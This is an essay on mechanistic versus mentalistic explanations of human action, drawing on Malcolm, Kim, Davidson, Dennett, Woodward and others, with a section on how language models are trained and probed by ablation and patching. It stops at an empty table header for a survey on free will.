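# Mechanistic and mentalistic explanations of human thought, and what they imply for language models

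## Two ways of explaining what people do

People mainly explain human behaviour either by what a person thought and wanted or by what happened in their body and brain. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella as she leaves the house. The usual explanation is that she thought it was going to rain and wanted to stay dry. A physiologist could instead explain that light from a dark sky fell on her retinas, which sent signals along the optic nerves to her brain. Activity then spread through the visual areas to the areas that control movement, and signals down her spinal cord made her forearm muscles contract, closing her fingers around the handle.

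The answer about rain is a mentalistic explanation, which accounts for behaviour by citing beliefs, desires, intentions and reasons. The answer about retinas and muscles is a mechanistic explanation, which accounts for behaviour by describing the parts of a system, what they do and how they are organised. Both seem to be true of the same act, and philosophers have long disagreed about how they fit together. The disagreement now extends to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their developers can inspect every number inside them, while the text they produce often reads as if someone with beliefs and reasons wrote it.

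### Explaining by reasons

A belief explains an action only together with a desire. McGinn also uses an umbrella to show this in *Belief, Desire, and Action*. The desire to stay dry will not lead anyone to take an umbrella unless they believe that umbrellas keep people dry, and that belief will not lead them to take one if they feel like getting soaked. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett states the general principle that a thinking system "does what it thinks will bring about what it wants". If the woman misread the forecast and the day stays fine, her action is still explained by her belief rather than by the actual weather. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that the primary reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude and a related belief, and that such reasons cause people's actions (Speaks, 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*).

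In everyday talk, people also explain behaviour without giving reasons, as when they say that Anne yawned during the lecture because she had not slept enough. The psychologist Bertram Malle (2000) calls such explanations "mechanical" in *F.EX*, a manual for classifying ordinary people's explanations of behaviour. In his scheme, something counts as a person's reason only if she was at least dimly aware of it when she acted and regarded it as reasonable grounds for acting. Malle suggests rephrasing an explanation to test whether it gives a reason. "She thought it would rain, and that was her reason for choosing to take the umbrella" makes sense. But if a woman's stomach aches because she ate too many cherries, it would be absurd to call the cherries her reason for choosing the ache.

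By this test, an explanation can mention a mental state and still be a cause explanation. Malle classes "Anne was worrying about the test results because she wanted to do well" as a cause explanation because Anne did not choose to worry. He treats unconscious "reasons" the same way. If Anne applauds because everyone else is applauding, but doesn't know that this is why, the others' applause is a cause of hers and not her reason for it. An explanation by reasons therefore claims that the person took a particular belief and desire into account, which can be false even if she had both.

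### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Lack of sleep is a cause of Anne's yawning, but citing it does not describe a mechanism. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives a much-cited definition of mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a looser version that many philosophers now accept: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. The weight of a heap of stones is the sum of the stones' weights, however they are arranged, but an eye would not see if its parts were rearranged.

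The encyclopedia's example of a heated balloon shows how a cause and a mechanism can both explain one event. The rise in temperature explains why the balloon expanded. The mechanism is that the molecules inside move faster and strike the skin with greater force. Similarly, a glance at the sky may have led the woman to reach for the umbrella. Knowing this is useful, but it doesn't explain how the glance led her hand to move.

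A good mechanistic explanation also lets us predict what would happen if something inside the system were different. The philosopher James Woodward, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires a model of a mechanism to show how the overall output would vary with changes to the components and to their inputs. If someone blocked the signals in the woman's optic nerves, the dark sky would no longer lead her to the umbrella. A radio forecast still might, because it reaches the brain by another route. An explanation that gets such cases right contains information about how the system works, as well as what it usually does.

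Bernhard Hommel's *Pseudo-mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) argues that many explanations in psychology fall short of this. A proper explanation of how a car moves, for example, needs an engine that turns energy into motion, a transmission that passes the motion on, wheels that push against the ground, and some idea of how these work together. An explanation at that level of detail applies to both petrol and electric cars. A pseudo-mechanistic explanation only assigns the phenomenon to a category or a place. For instance, some psychologists say that certain objects attract attention because of their "salience", which just means their power to attract attention. Similarly, the encyclopedia points out that saying a powder has a hallucinogenic virtue doesn't explain its effects.

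Naming a brain area can be an equally empty explanation. The right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, is active when people predict what someone with less information will do, such as where a person will look for an object that was moved while she was out of the room. Some researchers have concluded that having this region explains how people read one another's minds. Hommel objects that anyone who thinks mental activity is brain activity already expected some region to be active. It would help to know what input the region receives, what it does with that input, and what it passes on. He has the same complaint about mirror neurons, cells that are active both when an individual performs a movement and when it watches another perform it. He considers their discovery a great achievement, but since people can imitate what they see, some neurons had to link seeing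 and doing. The discovery does not explain how a visual image of a dance step becomes a set of commands to muscles.

Hommel's example from the study of thinking is the most relevant to comparing people with machines. Psychologists often sort answers to reasoning problems by whether they fit a standard of rationality, then propose that a rational, conscious system produces the answers that fit and an irrational, unconscious system produces the rest. As he describes them, these systems' only function is to produce the observations that led someone to propose them.

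An explanation can avoid this fault without mentioning neurons. Hommel counts a theory as mechanistic if it specifies the representations a mind uses and the processes that operate on them. Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, reserves the word for models that depict real parts of the system, but argues that other models can explain just as well. For example, one may break down a child's ability to do division into the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add. These abilities belong to the child as a whole, not to parts of the child, and one can look for separate evidence of each. Weiskopf's critics reply that an analysis that does not identify parts shows at best how the child might do division. He answers that the separate evidence distinguishes a confirmed analysis from a guess. Hommel and Weiskopf disagree largely about the word "mechanism", since both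 accept explanations in terms of information and procedures. Weiskopf also describes how, in unfinished models, words such as "process", "control" and "regulate" stand in for something that nobody has yet identified.

### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to distinguish these kinds of explanation. He held that fully understanding a device that processes information requires understanding it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

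The top level is what the device computes and why. The register adds because addition fits our idea of a fair bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each. Returning an item for a refund should bring the total spent on it to zero. Together these conditions define addition, so a register that multiplied would be unsuitable, however well it was built.

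The level below that is the procedure and the way the device represents numbers. A register typically uses decimal digits, adds the rightmost digits first and carries one when the sum exceeds nine. It could have used binary digits and a different routine. The choice of representation makes some operations easy and others hard. Multiplication, for example, is much harder in Roman numerals than in Arabic ones. The last level is the physical material that carries out the procedure. Marr points out that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same procedure as the register's transistors, although the two have almost nothing in common physically.

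The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a question that belongs at one level may have no satisfying answer at another. Marr's example is the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations as one looks at it. Part of the explanation must be a network of neurons with two stable states, but Marr thinks few people would be satisfied with an account that didn't mention that the drawing has two equally plausible interpretations as a solid object. He also notes that different procedures for the same task tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, so mistakes are useful evidence about which procedure is being used.

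None of his three levels refers to beliefs or desires, and a cash register presumably has neither. In Daniel Dennett's related scheme, one of the three "stances" is explanation by belief and desire. The three levels are not all mechanistic by the standard of Hommel, who accepts that the procedure and the material can be explained mechanistically but doubts that an analysis of what task a system carries out explains, on its own, how anything happens.

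### Three senses of "pattern matching"

People often claim that language models only match patterns, and sometimes say the same about humans. "Matching patterns" can mean at least three different procedures. We can distinguish them with a school exercise: "Ann has 47 stamps and Ben has 38. How many do they have altogether?"

In the simplest procedure, a system looks up the question in a stored list of questions and answers. If the list contains this question, the system returns 85. If someone changes 38 to 39, or Ann to Sue, there is no matching entry, and the system has nothing to return.

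A system that associates surface features can cope with new names and numbers. It might have learned that "altogether" usually goes with adding, so it adds the two numbers it finds and gets 85. But it fails when the same word appears in a problem that requires subtraction: "Ann and Ben have 85 stamps altogether, and Ben has 38. How many does Ann have?" The system adds again and answers 123, when the right answer is 47.

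A trained network can respond to similarities at many levels of abstraction at once. The two stamp problems use similar words but describe different kinds of situation. The first gives the two parts, and the second gives the whole and one part. A network whose training has made it sensitive to the kind of situation will group the second problem with other problems about a missing part, most of which do not contain the word "altogether", and will subtract. It could also respond to the numbers at several levels, with some components responding to their rough size and others to their last digits.

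When people argue about whether thought is pattern matching, they use the term in this broad sense, to mean responding to an input by its likeness to patterns learned before, at any level of abstraction, in a way that depends partly on the input's content. This dependence on content distinguishes pattern matching from what cognitive scientists call a structured model, an inner representation with separable parts and relations that works the same whatever fills its slots. The rule for carrying, for example, applies to any digits, familiar or not, whether they count stamps or sheep. A network that only responds to likeness should do better on some numbers and stories than others, even when the arithmetic is equally simple. The boundary is not sharp, though. If the likeness becomes so abstract that names, wording and particular numbers make no difference, it is hard to say how the network still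 differs from a system that follows the rule.

Hommel's complaint applies here too. Someone who explains a wrong answer by "pattern matching" and a right one by "reasoning" has sorted the answers into two groups without explaining either. Explaining them would require describing what the patterns are, how the system stores them and how it compares a new case with them. Saying only that the woman took her umbrella "by thinking" is no better.

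### How a language model works

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Its parameters start out random. A training program feeds the model existing text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The error is zero if *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes in rules for grammar or arithmetic, so whatever the model uses to add 47 and 38 is there because it reduced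 the error.

To produce text, the computer picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. At this stage the model continues text in the style of its training material, so it may well follow a question with a list of more questions. Developers therefore adjust its parameters further, first to imitate good example answers and then to favour answers preferred by human judges or by another model standing in for them. For mathematics and programming, they also reward answers that pass an automatic check, and models trained this way often work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. After this further training, the probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how existing text would continue.

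"It predicts the next token" describes the model's first training task and the form of its output. In Marr's terms, this description belongs near the top level, and it doesn't specify the procedure. The model could produce the token "85" by looking up a stored case, by adding whenever "altogether" appears, or by carrying digits by rule. Philosophers of science use the term "phenomenal model" for a description that covers a system's inputs and outputs but leaves out its internal causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a model can be accurate without describing the underlying mechanism.

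Researchers have to look inside the model to find the procedure. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and update every list through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head gives each position it can draw on a weight, based on its relevance to the current position, and brings over information in proportion to the weights. For example, at the end of the stamp problem, one head might bring over information from the position of "47". Other components then process each position separately.

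Ablation means switching off a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, to see what the model can no longer do. Patching means replacing a component's activity with activity recorded on another input. Suppose a researcher runs the model on the stamp problem and records what one head does, then runs it again with 57 in place of 47, so that the answer becomes 95. If putting the recorded activity into the second run changes the answer back to 85, the head was carrying information about Ann's stamps that the model used. Both methods make the kind of change Woodward's condition requires, and a researcher can repeat them on identical runs, which no one can do with a living brain. However, a component may seem important only because removing it disturbs everything after it, and one that seems to do nothing may have a duplicate that takes over.

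### Three separate questions

Discussions of minds and machines often conflate separate questions. One is whether a mechanistic explanation could suffice for human thought. If it could, a complete account of the parts and processes in a woman's head would fully explain her taking an umbrella. What sort of mechanism it would be is a different question.

Whether the mechanism is pattern matching is a separate question. Someone who believes that neurons account for all of human thinking may also believe that neurons implement structured models, with rules that apply to any content. Others may think that pattern matching accounts for nearly everything people do when they reason, but cannot account for some part of mental life, such as conscious experience.

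Another question is whether knowing a mechanism rules out a mental description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists reasons and inferences among the things that are not mechanisms, although mechanisms realise them, because one thought is a reason for another through a logical relation and not merely a causal one. An engineer who knows every wire in a cash register can still correctly say that it adds. It is disputed, for people as well as for language models, whether believing and wanting are like adding in this respect.

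## Whether a complete mechanism leaves room for reasons

Suppose neuroscientists completed the physiologist's explanation of how the woman came to take her umbrella, and it never mentioned rain or a wish to stay dry. Some philosophers conclude that her thoughts and desires would then have played no part in her action. Others hold that her belief and desire caused the action through her brain cells, so both explanations are true. Nobody has a complete physiological explanation of any human action, so the dispute is about what would follow from one.

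### Malcolm's man on the ladder

In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), Norman Malcolm argued that mechanistic and mentalistic explanations exclude each other. He defined mechanism as the doctrine that a neurophysiological theory could explain and predict every movement of human bodies, except those that outside forces produce. On this view, a body is as complete a causal system as a petrol engine. The theory's laws would have the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in state q, it makes movement m", and none would refer to purposes.

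In Malcolm's example, the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and he climbs a ladder to get it back. The ordinary explanation relies on the principle that if someone wants his hat and believes he must climb a ladder to get it, he will climb unless something stops him, such as a fear of heights or a suspicion that someone will take the ladder away. Malcolm held that this principle is true because of what the words mean. If nothing stopped the man and he still stayed on the ground, then he didn't want his hat back. By contrast, only observation can show whether a neural law holds, because the description of a brain state never implies by its meaning that an arm will rise, however many obstacles we exclude.

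He therefore thought that neural laws could not be more basic than the principle about wanting. If hunger depends on a chemical condition of the tissues, the regularity that people get hungry after so many hours without food fails whenever that condition is absent. The principle about wanting cannot fail in this way, and no experiment could prove it false, because it is true by meaning and does not depend on any fact of nature. A complete neural theory could show at most that the principle applies to nobody.

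Malcolm argued that, since the theory gives sufficient causes for each of the man's movements, the man would have gone up the ladder in the same way even if he had not intended to get his hat, or to climb at all. But if an intention causes a movement, the movement would not have happened without it. So the man's intention did not cause his movements, and since the theory covers everyone, nobody's intention ever causes a movement. Malcolm also thought that people could not have intentions that do nothing, because the concept of an intention is too closely tied to its effects on behaviour. The mechanist must therefore hold that nobody intends, wants or believes anything.

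Malcolm supported this with a story in which a man turns a knob and a door opens. We then learn that a hidden electric device opened the door at that moment and that turning the knob had no effect, so we have to take back the claim that he opened it. If a second device turned the knob, we have to take back the claim that he turned it. The man can still insist that he moved his hand, until the neural theory supplies a cause for that too. Malcolm noticed that the devices made ineffective an action that would normally have worked, whereas a person does nothing else in order to move his hand. This difference seems to damage his argument more than he allowed. A hidden motor bypasses the man by opening the door in a second way, but hands always move by nerve impulses. The dispute is over whether those impulses bypass his intention or carry it out.

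Malcolm then argued that nobody can consistently assert mechanism. To assert something, a person must utter a sentence intentionally. If mechanism is true, nobody does anything intentionally, so anyone who asserted it would be a counterexample to it. The sentence "I am unconscious" is similarly odd, but other people can say that I am unconscious and be right. Malcolm also argued that nobody could hold mechanism on rational grounds, because a mechanist's utterance would have causes but the mechanist would have no reason for making it. He did not conclude that mechanism is false. He thought that science ought to be able to confirm such a theory, and called the result a harsh and perhaps insoluble antinomy, meaning a conflict between two principles that both seem compelling.

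Everything here rests on the claim that the man would have climbed in the same way without his intention. To judge it, we have to ask what else would have been different. If his brain would have been different too, the neural theory does not predict the same movements. Malcolm saw this and discussed several views on which the intention could not disappear alone:

- If the intention simply is a brain state, he replied, we would have to look for its location in the brain, and it makes no sense to do so.
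- If the brain state causes both the intention and the movement, then it could have turned out that people always do the opposite of what they intend, which is absurd.
- If having an intention is only a matter of behaving in certain ways, it is hard to describe a man who means to climb and stops because he suddenly thinks he will look ridiculous.

These replies vary in strength and do not cover every way an intention might depend on a brain. In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he had not really proved the two explanations incompatible, and said that his paper would be worthwhile if it provoked a convincing defence of the opposite view.

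### Churchland on belief as a failing theory

Paul Churchland thinks it may well be true that nobody believes anything, a claim Malcolm thought absurd. *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) argues that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires belongs to a theory, usually called folk psychology, and that this theory is doing badly. Churchland says it doesn't help explain why we sleep, what mental illness is, how memory finds the relevant fact in an instant, or how someone hits a moving car with a snowball, and that it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. He adds that its categories fit poorly with physics, chemistry and biology, which increasingly fit with one another. Scientists gave up alchemy and the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric because of similar failings, and Churchland expects neuroscience to replace the concepts of belief and desire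 in the same way.

The completeness of the neural account matters less to Churchland's argument than to Malcolm's. If neuroscientists found brain states that matched our beliefs one by one, Churchland would lose his main reason for eliminating beliefs, but Malcolm's argument would be no stronger or weaker.

Churchland also answered the charge that he could not believe his own theory. He compared it to the argument that anyone who denies vital spirit, the substance once thought to make bodies alive, must by their own account be dead, so their words are meaningless noise. That argument fails because it assumes that only vital spirit could make someone alive. Malcolm similarly assumes that only beliefs and intentions could turn a noise into an assertion, when a later theory might explain assertion differently. This reply removes the contradiction, but Churchland still needs to explain what it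 is for evidence to support a claim, and for a person to respond to that support, without reintroducing belief under another name. He offered only sketches of such an explanation.

His verdict on folk psychology also depends on what we judge it by. It was never much of an attempt to explain sleep. But when two people agree by telephone to meet at a station on Thursday, they usually do, and anyone who overheard the call could have predicted it. No neuroscientist could make that prediction from a brain scan. Since folk psychology predicts this well in its own field, it is not obviously like alchemy.

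### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim reached a conclusion close to Malcolm's without relying on the meanings of words. He refined his argument over many years, notably in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). The argument applies to the woman with the umbrella as follows.

1. Her believing that it will rain is not identical with any physical state of her brain.
2. What she believes nevertheless depends on her physical state, so there could be no difference in her beliefs without some physical difference.
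3. Whenever a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time. The movement of her hand is a physical event.
4. No event has two distinct sufficient causes at the same time, unless it is a case of overdetermination, as when two assassins' bullets hit a victim at the same moment and either would have killed him.
5. Beliefs and brain states do not regularly overdetermine movements in the way that the two bullets overdetermine a death.
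6. Therefore her belief did not cause her hand to move.

Philosophers call this the causal exclusion argument. The second premise rules out the reply that beliefs cause only other beliefs, while neurons move the hands. A later belief exists only because the brain is in a suitable state, so anything that causes the belief must also cause that state, which already has a physical cause.

Kim wanted to show that people who accept the second and third premises cannot comfortably keep the first. He did not want to conclude that reasons do nothing, and for beliefs and desires he recommended giving up the first premise. On his account, we first define a belief by its causal job, such as leading people who want to stay dry to take umbrellas, and then find the brain state that does this job. The belief's power to move a hand is then the power of that state. He did not think the felt quality of experience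 could be reduced in this way.

The argument does not require that the past fixes the future. Eddy Nahmias (2006) makes this point in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, where he separates the fear that our choices have earlier causes from the fear that our minds have no effects. If random quantum events in the brain were enough to cause a movement, the belief would still play no part in causing it.

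Many critics suspect that the argument proves too much. Cells depend on molecules and molecules on particles, so the same reasoning seems to show that viruses never cause illness. Kim replied that wholes have causal powers that their parts lack. A ten-kilogram stone, for example, can press down with a force that no single particle in it can exert. On his account, properties compete as causes only when they belong to the same thing, such as a brain's having a belief and its being in a neural state. This reply preserves the stone's causal powers, but it is less clear that it preserves those of properties such as being a lung or being a currency, which also seem distinct from the particular physical states that realise them.

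### What causes a belief and what justifies it

Malcolm's claim that mechanists cannot have rational grounds resembles an earlier argument by the writer C. S. Lewis. In the first edition of *Miracles* (1947), Lewis argued that naturalism, the view that nature is a single system of causes with nothing outside it, refutes itself. We stop trusting a belief once we can fully explain it by irrational causes. If naturalism is true, he thought, irrational causes fully explain every belief, including the belief in naturalism.

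The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe answered Lewis at a meeting of the Socratic Club in Oxford in February 1948. She objected that he had confused irrational causes with merely non-rational ones. We distrust beliefs that come from irrational causes, such as prejudice and delirium, because we know that such beliefs are often wrong, but we have no such evidence against beliefs that come from the firing of nerve cells. She also pointed out that we find out whether an argument is valid by examining whether its premises support its conclusion. An explanation of how the thinker's brain produced the steps could not make a valid proof invalid.

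Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition and distinguished two meanings of "because". In "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", the word introduces a cause. In "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet", it introduces a ground for thinking he is ill, since staying in bed did not make him ill. Given this distinction, even if every belief has a neural cause, it doesn't follow that no belief has good grounds.

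Lewis built his revised chapter around a remaining difficulty. If neurons fully account for what each of us comes to believe, what could make it true that a person believes something *because* she saw that the evidence supports it? A pupil can guess a correct answer while a proof of it lies open on his desk. His answer has a cause and there are good grounds for it, but he did not give it on those grounds. Anscombe later acknowledged that the chapter dealt with a serious problem. Her distinction shows that a belief can have both a physical cause and a justification, but it does not explain how the justification could be part of why someone came to hold the belief.

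### Reasons as causes

The best-known answer to the corresponding problem about action is Davidson's view, in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), that reasons cause actions. Suppose the woman wants to stay dry and thinks that it will rain, but she also promised to return the umbrella to a friend today. She has two reasons for taking it. If she took it because of the promise and not because of the rain, Davidson would say this is because the belief and desire related to the promise caused her to take it and the others did not. Without a causal link, we could say only that she had both reasons and took the umbrella, not which reason she acted on.

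This conflicts with Malcolm's view that wanting and doing are linked by meaning. Davidson pointed out that whether one event causes another does not depend on how we describe them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by its meaning, but if a cigarette started the fire, that was an ordinary causal relation which someone had to discover. Similarly, the words "wanted his hat" may be connected in meaning with "climbed the ladder", but the man's coming to want his hat was also an event in his brain, which a neural law covers under a different description.

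In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson argued that every mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect kinds of belief with kinds of brain state. The philosopher Hilary Bok similarly says in Live Science's *Is Free Will an Illusion?* that to call something a person's choice "simply redescribes" its neural cause. Kim and others replied to Davidson that his view lets a mental event cause an action but doesn't show that its being a reason makes any difference. Fred Dretske illustrated the worry with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken if they had meant something else or nothing. If the event in the woman's brain moved her hand only through its electrical and chemical properties, the fact that it was a belief about rain may have been as irrelevant as the meaning of the song.

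Davidson himself found another gap, which he illustrated with a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have justified it from his point of view, but he did not drop the man for that reason, or even intentionally. A reason has to cause an action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could define what that way is.

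Alvin Goldman replied to Malcolm in *The Compatibility of Mechanism and Purpose* (1969). He accepted that a desire causes behaviour only if the behaviour would not have happened without it, leaving aside cases where another cause would have produced the behaviour anyway. But he denied that a sufficient neural cause makes the desire unnecessary. Suppose laws of nature tie the man's desire for his hat to a certain neural state, so that he never has one without the other. Then without the desire he would not have been in that state and would not have climbed.

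Goldman's reply defeats Malcolm's inference, but it doesn't establish that desires are causes. Suppose a hall lamp and a kitchen lamp are on the same switch. Given the wiring, if the hall lamp were not lit, the kitchen lamp would not be lit either, but the hall lamp does not cause the kitchen lamp to light. Similarly, a desire tied by law to a neural state might always accompany the action without causing it.

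### Patterns that the small-scale account leaves out

One way to show that beliefs matter to explanation is to find something that we can explain only by mentioning them. Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) starts with an example from economics, Gresham's law, which says roughly that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event, but people pay with coins, notes, cheques and strings of shells, so a physical description of all payments would be an endless list of things with nothing physical in common. Gresham's law describes a regularity that physics has no terms for. Fodor thought that psychology is in the same position, because different physical states can amount to the same belief, which philosophers call multiple realization. The woman and her neighbour both take umbrellas because they believe that it will rain, although the brain activity underlying that belief presumably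 differs between them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, most philosophers who defined mental states by what they do, rather than by what they are made of, concluded from this that details of implementation might matter to a clinician but were irrelevant to a theorist of mind. They paid little attention even when neuroscientists explained kinds of learning, such as blocking, in terms of cells. In blocking, an animal that has learned to expect a shock after a tone learns nothing about a light that comes on with the tone. This neglect does not follow from Fodor's argument. He held that laws outside basic physics have exceptions, and that explaining the exceptions usually means looking at a lower level.

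Kim used Fodor's own premise, multiple realization, against him. In a 1992 paper, Kim pointed out that jade is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Testing jadeite teaches us nothing about nephrite, he argued, so there is no proper science of jade. By the same reasoning, if the states that count as believing it will rain have nothing physical in common, we have no reason to expect what we learn from one believer to hold for the next. Fodor could answer only that it plainly does. People who expect rain do tend to take umbrellas, whatever the differences between their brains, and this regularity needs explaining even if nobody knows why such different mechanisms all produce it.

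Daniel Dennett gave an account of what such a regularity consists in. He described three stances we can take to predict what something will do, such as a chess computer's next move. In the physical stance, we calculate the currents in its circuits. In the design stance, we work out the move from its program, assuming that it runs properly. In the intentional stance, we assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and predict that it will capture an undefended queen. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, including how his fingers will dial and his vocal cords vibrate. The Martians would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other finger movements and vibrations would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

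*Real Patterns* (1991) gives a test for whether a pattern is really there. Data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item. A picture of black and white bars with a few stray dots contains a pattern, because "bars, except for these dots" takes less space than a list of every dot. Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. A certain group of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps, and someone who knows this can predict where it will be without calculating the state of each cell. The glider is therefore a real pattern, even though the rules for individual cells determine everything that happens on the grid.

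To add anything, the higher-level description should group together cases that the lower-level one leaves separate. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* uses a thermostat as a contrast. We can say that it tries to keep a room close to 68 degrees, or that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. A single kind of causal chain explains this behavior, so talk of the thermostat's goal adds nothing. The woman, however, might fetch the umbrella from the hall, ask her son to bring it, or buy another at the station. These movements have little in common, but her belief and desire explain them all.

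A glider helps an observer make predictions, but Kim's question was about causes. The glider's motions might be only a convenient summary of what the cells cause. Dennett also accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. Fodor, by contrast, took beliefs to be particular states inside the head that cause behaviour.

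### The pigeon and the intervention test

Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) gives a counterexample to the exclusion argument's premise that a sufficient cause leaves no room for another. A trainer has taught a pigeon called Sophie to peck at red things and nothing else. He shows her a scarlet triangle and she pecks. She would have pecked just as readily at a crimson one, so the scarlet triangle's redness mattered and its particular shade was a detail. But its being scarlet was sufficient, since anything scarlet would have made her peck in this situation. The premise therefore wrongly implies that its being red did nothing.

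Yablo's explanation is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means it should include what the effect required and leave out what made no difference. "Scarlet" is too specific here, and "coloured" is too general because Sophie would have ignored a green triangle. If the trainer had rewarded her only for pecking at scarlet, "scarlet" would have been right. Red and scarlet also do not compete in the way Kim's fourth premise assumes distinct sufficient causes must. Scarlet is one way of being red, so they were not two separate influences on the pigeon, like two bullets that would each have been enough.

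James Woodward turned the idea into a test that experimenters can use. On his view, one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first, that is, by changing the first from outside in a way that affects the second only through the first. Call the exact pattern of neural activity by which the woman believes in rain this morning N1. Suppose a neighbour convinces her that the clouds will pass, while she still wants to stay dry and still knows where the umbrella is. She leaves it behind. If we instead replace N1 with a slightly different pattern, N2, in which some cells fire a few milliseconds later but she expects rain exactly as before, she takes the umbrella. So whether she takes it depends on whether she believes it will rain, not on which of the two patterns underlies the belief.

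Nobody has made the second change in a person, so that half is a thought experiment. Woodward's own example, in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008), draws on experiments with monkeys. Researchers recorded from a part of the brain involved in planning to reach, and could tell which target a monkey intended to reach for accurately enough to use the signals to control a cursor. The firing of individual cells varies between occasions even when the monkey intends to reach for the same target. Which target it will reach for depends on the overall pattern that marks the intention, not on those variations.

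The test improves on Goldman's reply. The hall lamp fails it because unscrewing the hall bulb leaves the kitchen lamp lit, while the woman's belief passes because changing it changes her behaviour. The test also undermines Kim's fourth premise, at least if causes are what make a difference to their effects. A belief can still cause behaviour when a neural state is sufficient for that behaviour, just as a thing's being red can still cause an effect when its being scarlet is sufficient. Malcolm's claim that the man would have climbed the ladder without his intention looks false, because without that intention his brain would have been in some state that did not make him climb it.

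But Kim's second premise implies that we can't change someone's belief without changing her brain, whereas we can unscrew the hall bulb without touching the switch. Michael Baumgartner objected that Woodward's test therefore can't show that beliefs are causes. A fair test has to hold every other cause steady, including the neural state, and the belief can't change while the neural state is held steady. Woodward replied that we should not demand a separation that is impossible in principle. Nobody could make the triangle stop being red while keeping it scarlet, yet we don't infer that its redness had no effect. This reply is reasonable, provided that beliefs are related to neural states roughly as red is related to scarlet.

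Anyone who understands colour words can tell that scarlet is a kind of red, but we can't tell from a description of firing cells that they amount to an expectation of rain. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* offers one way to connect the two, arguing that the effect of a pattern of neural activity depends on how the rest of the nervous system interprets it. It says that the organism's history and its species' evolution ground this interpretation, and that in this sense meaning drives the mechanism. If so, the brain differs from Dretske's glass, which has no history of responding to words. Someone like Kim could accept all of this and add that the rest of the nervous system also works by firing cells.

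Kim had a further objection, which no experiment can settle. He thought causing something means producing it through a continuous physical process, and that making a difference is not enough. On this view, the neurons do all the producing, and Woodward's test only identifies which description is most useful for predicting and controlling people. Those who think a cause is just something that makes a difference will find nothing missing from Woodward's test. I doubt either side can refute the other without relying on its own idea of a cause.

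The test can also identify a neural detail, rather than a belief, as the cause. Suppose the woman's hand trembles as it closes around the handle, and the tremor depends on whether her brain is in N1 or N2. Then the neural detail caused the tremor and the belief did not. Christian List and Peter Menzies argued in 2009 that whether a lower-level cause excludes a higher-level one is therefore an empirical question, to be settled case by case. The climber's desire and belief also pass the test, since without them he would have kept hold of the rope, so passing it shows that a belief made a difference but not that it was the person's reason.

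### How people judge decisions with neural causes

Malcolm admitted in his postscript that when he imagines the neural causes of a string of sounds, the sounds tend to stop seeming like speech to him, and he wondered whether a false picture was responsible. Nahmias later measured a similar reaction in people with no training in philosophy.

In earlier studies, Nahmias and his colleagues had found that most people do not object to the idea that everything has a cause. In one of their stories, a supercomputer deduces from the laws of nature, twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank. Of the 21 people who answered, 76% said that Jeremy robbed it of his own free will (Cova and Kitano, 2014, *Experimental Philosophy and the Compatibility of Free Will and Determinism*). Nahmias suspected that people object instead to explanations that seem to bypass a person's conscious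 thinking.

To test this, he invented a planet, Erta, whose inhabitants look, talk and behave much as we do. Students at Georgia State University read one of two versions. In the neural version, Ertan neuroscientists have discovered that chemical reactions and neurological processes in the brain completely cause every decision and action, and that genes and physical environment completely cause those processes. In the psychological version, Ertan psychologists have discovered that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause all decisions and actions, and that genes and upbringing completely cause those thoughts, desires and plans. The students then said whether Ertans can act of their own free will, and whether Ertans deserve credit or blame.

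| | Neural version | Psychological version |
|---|---|---|
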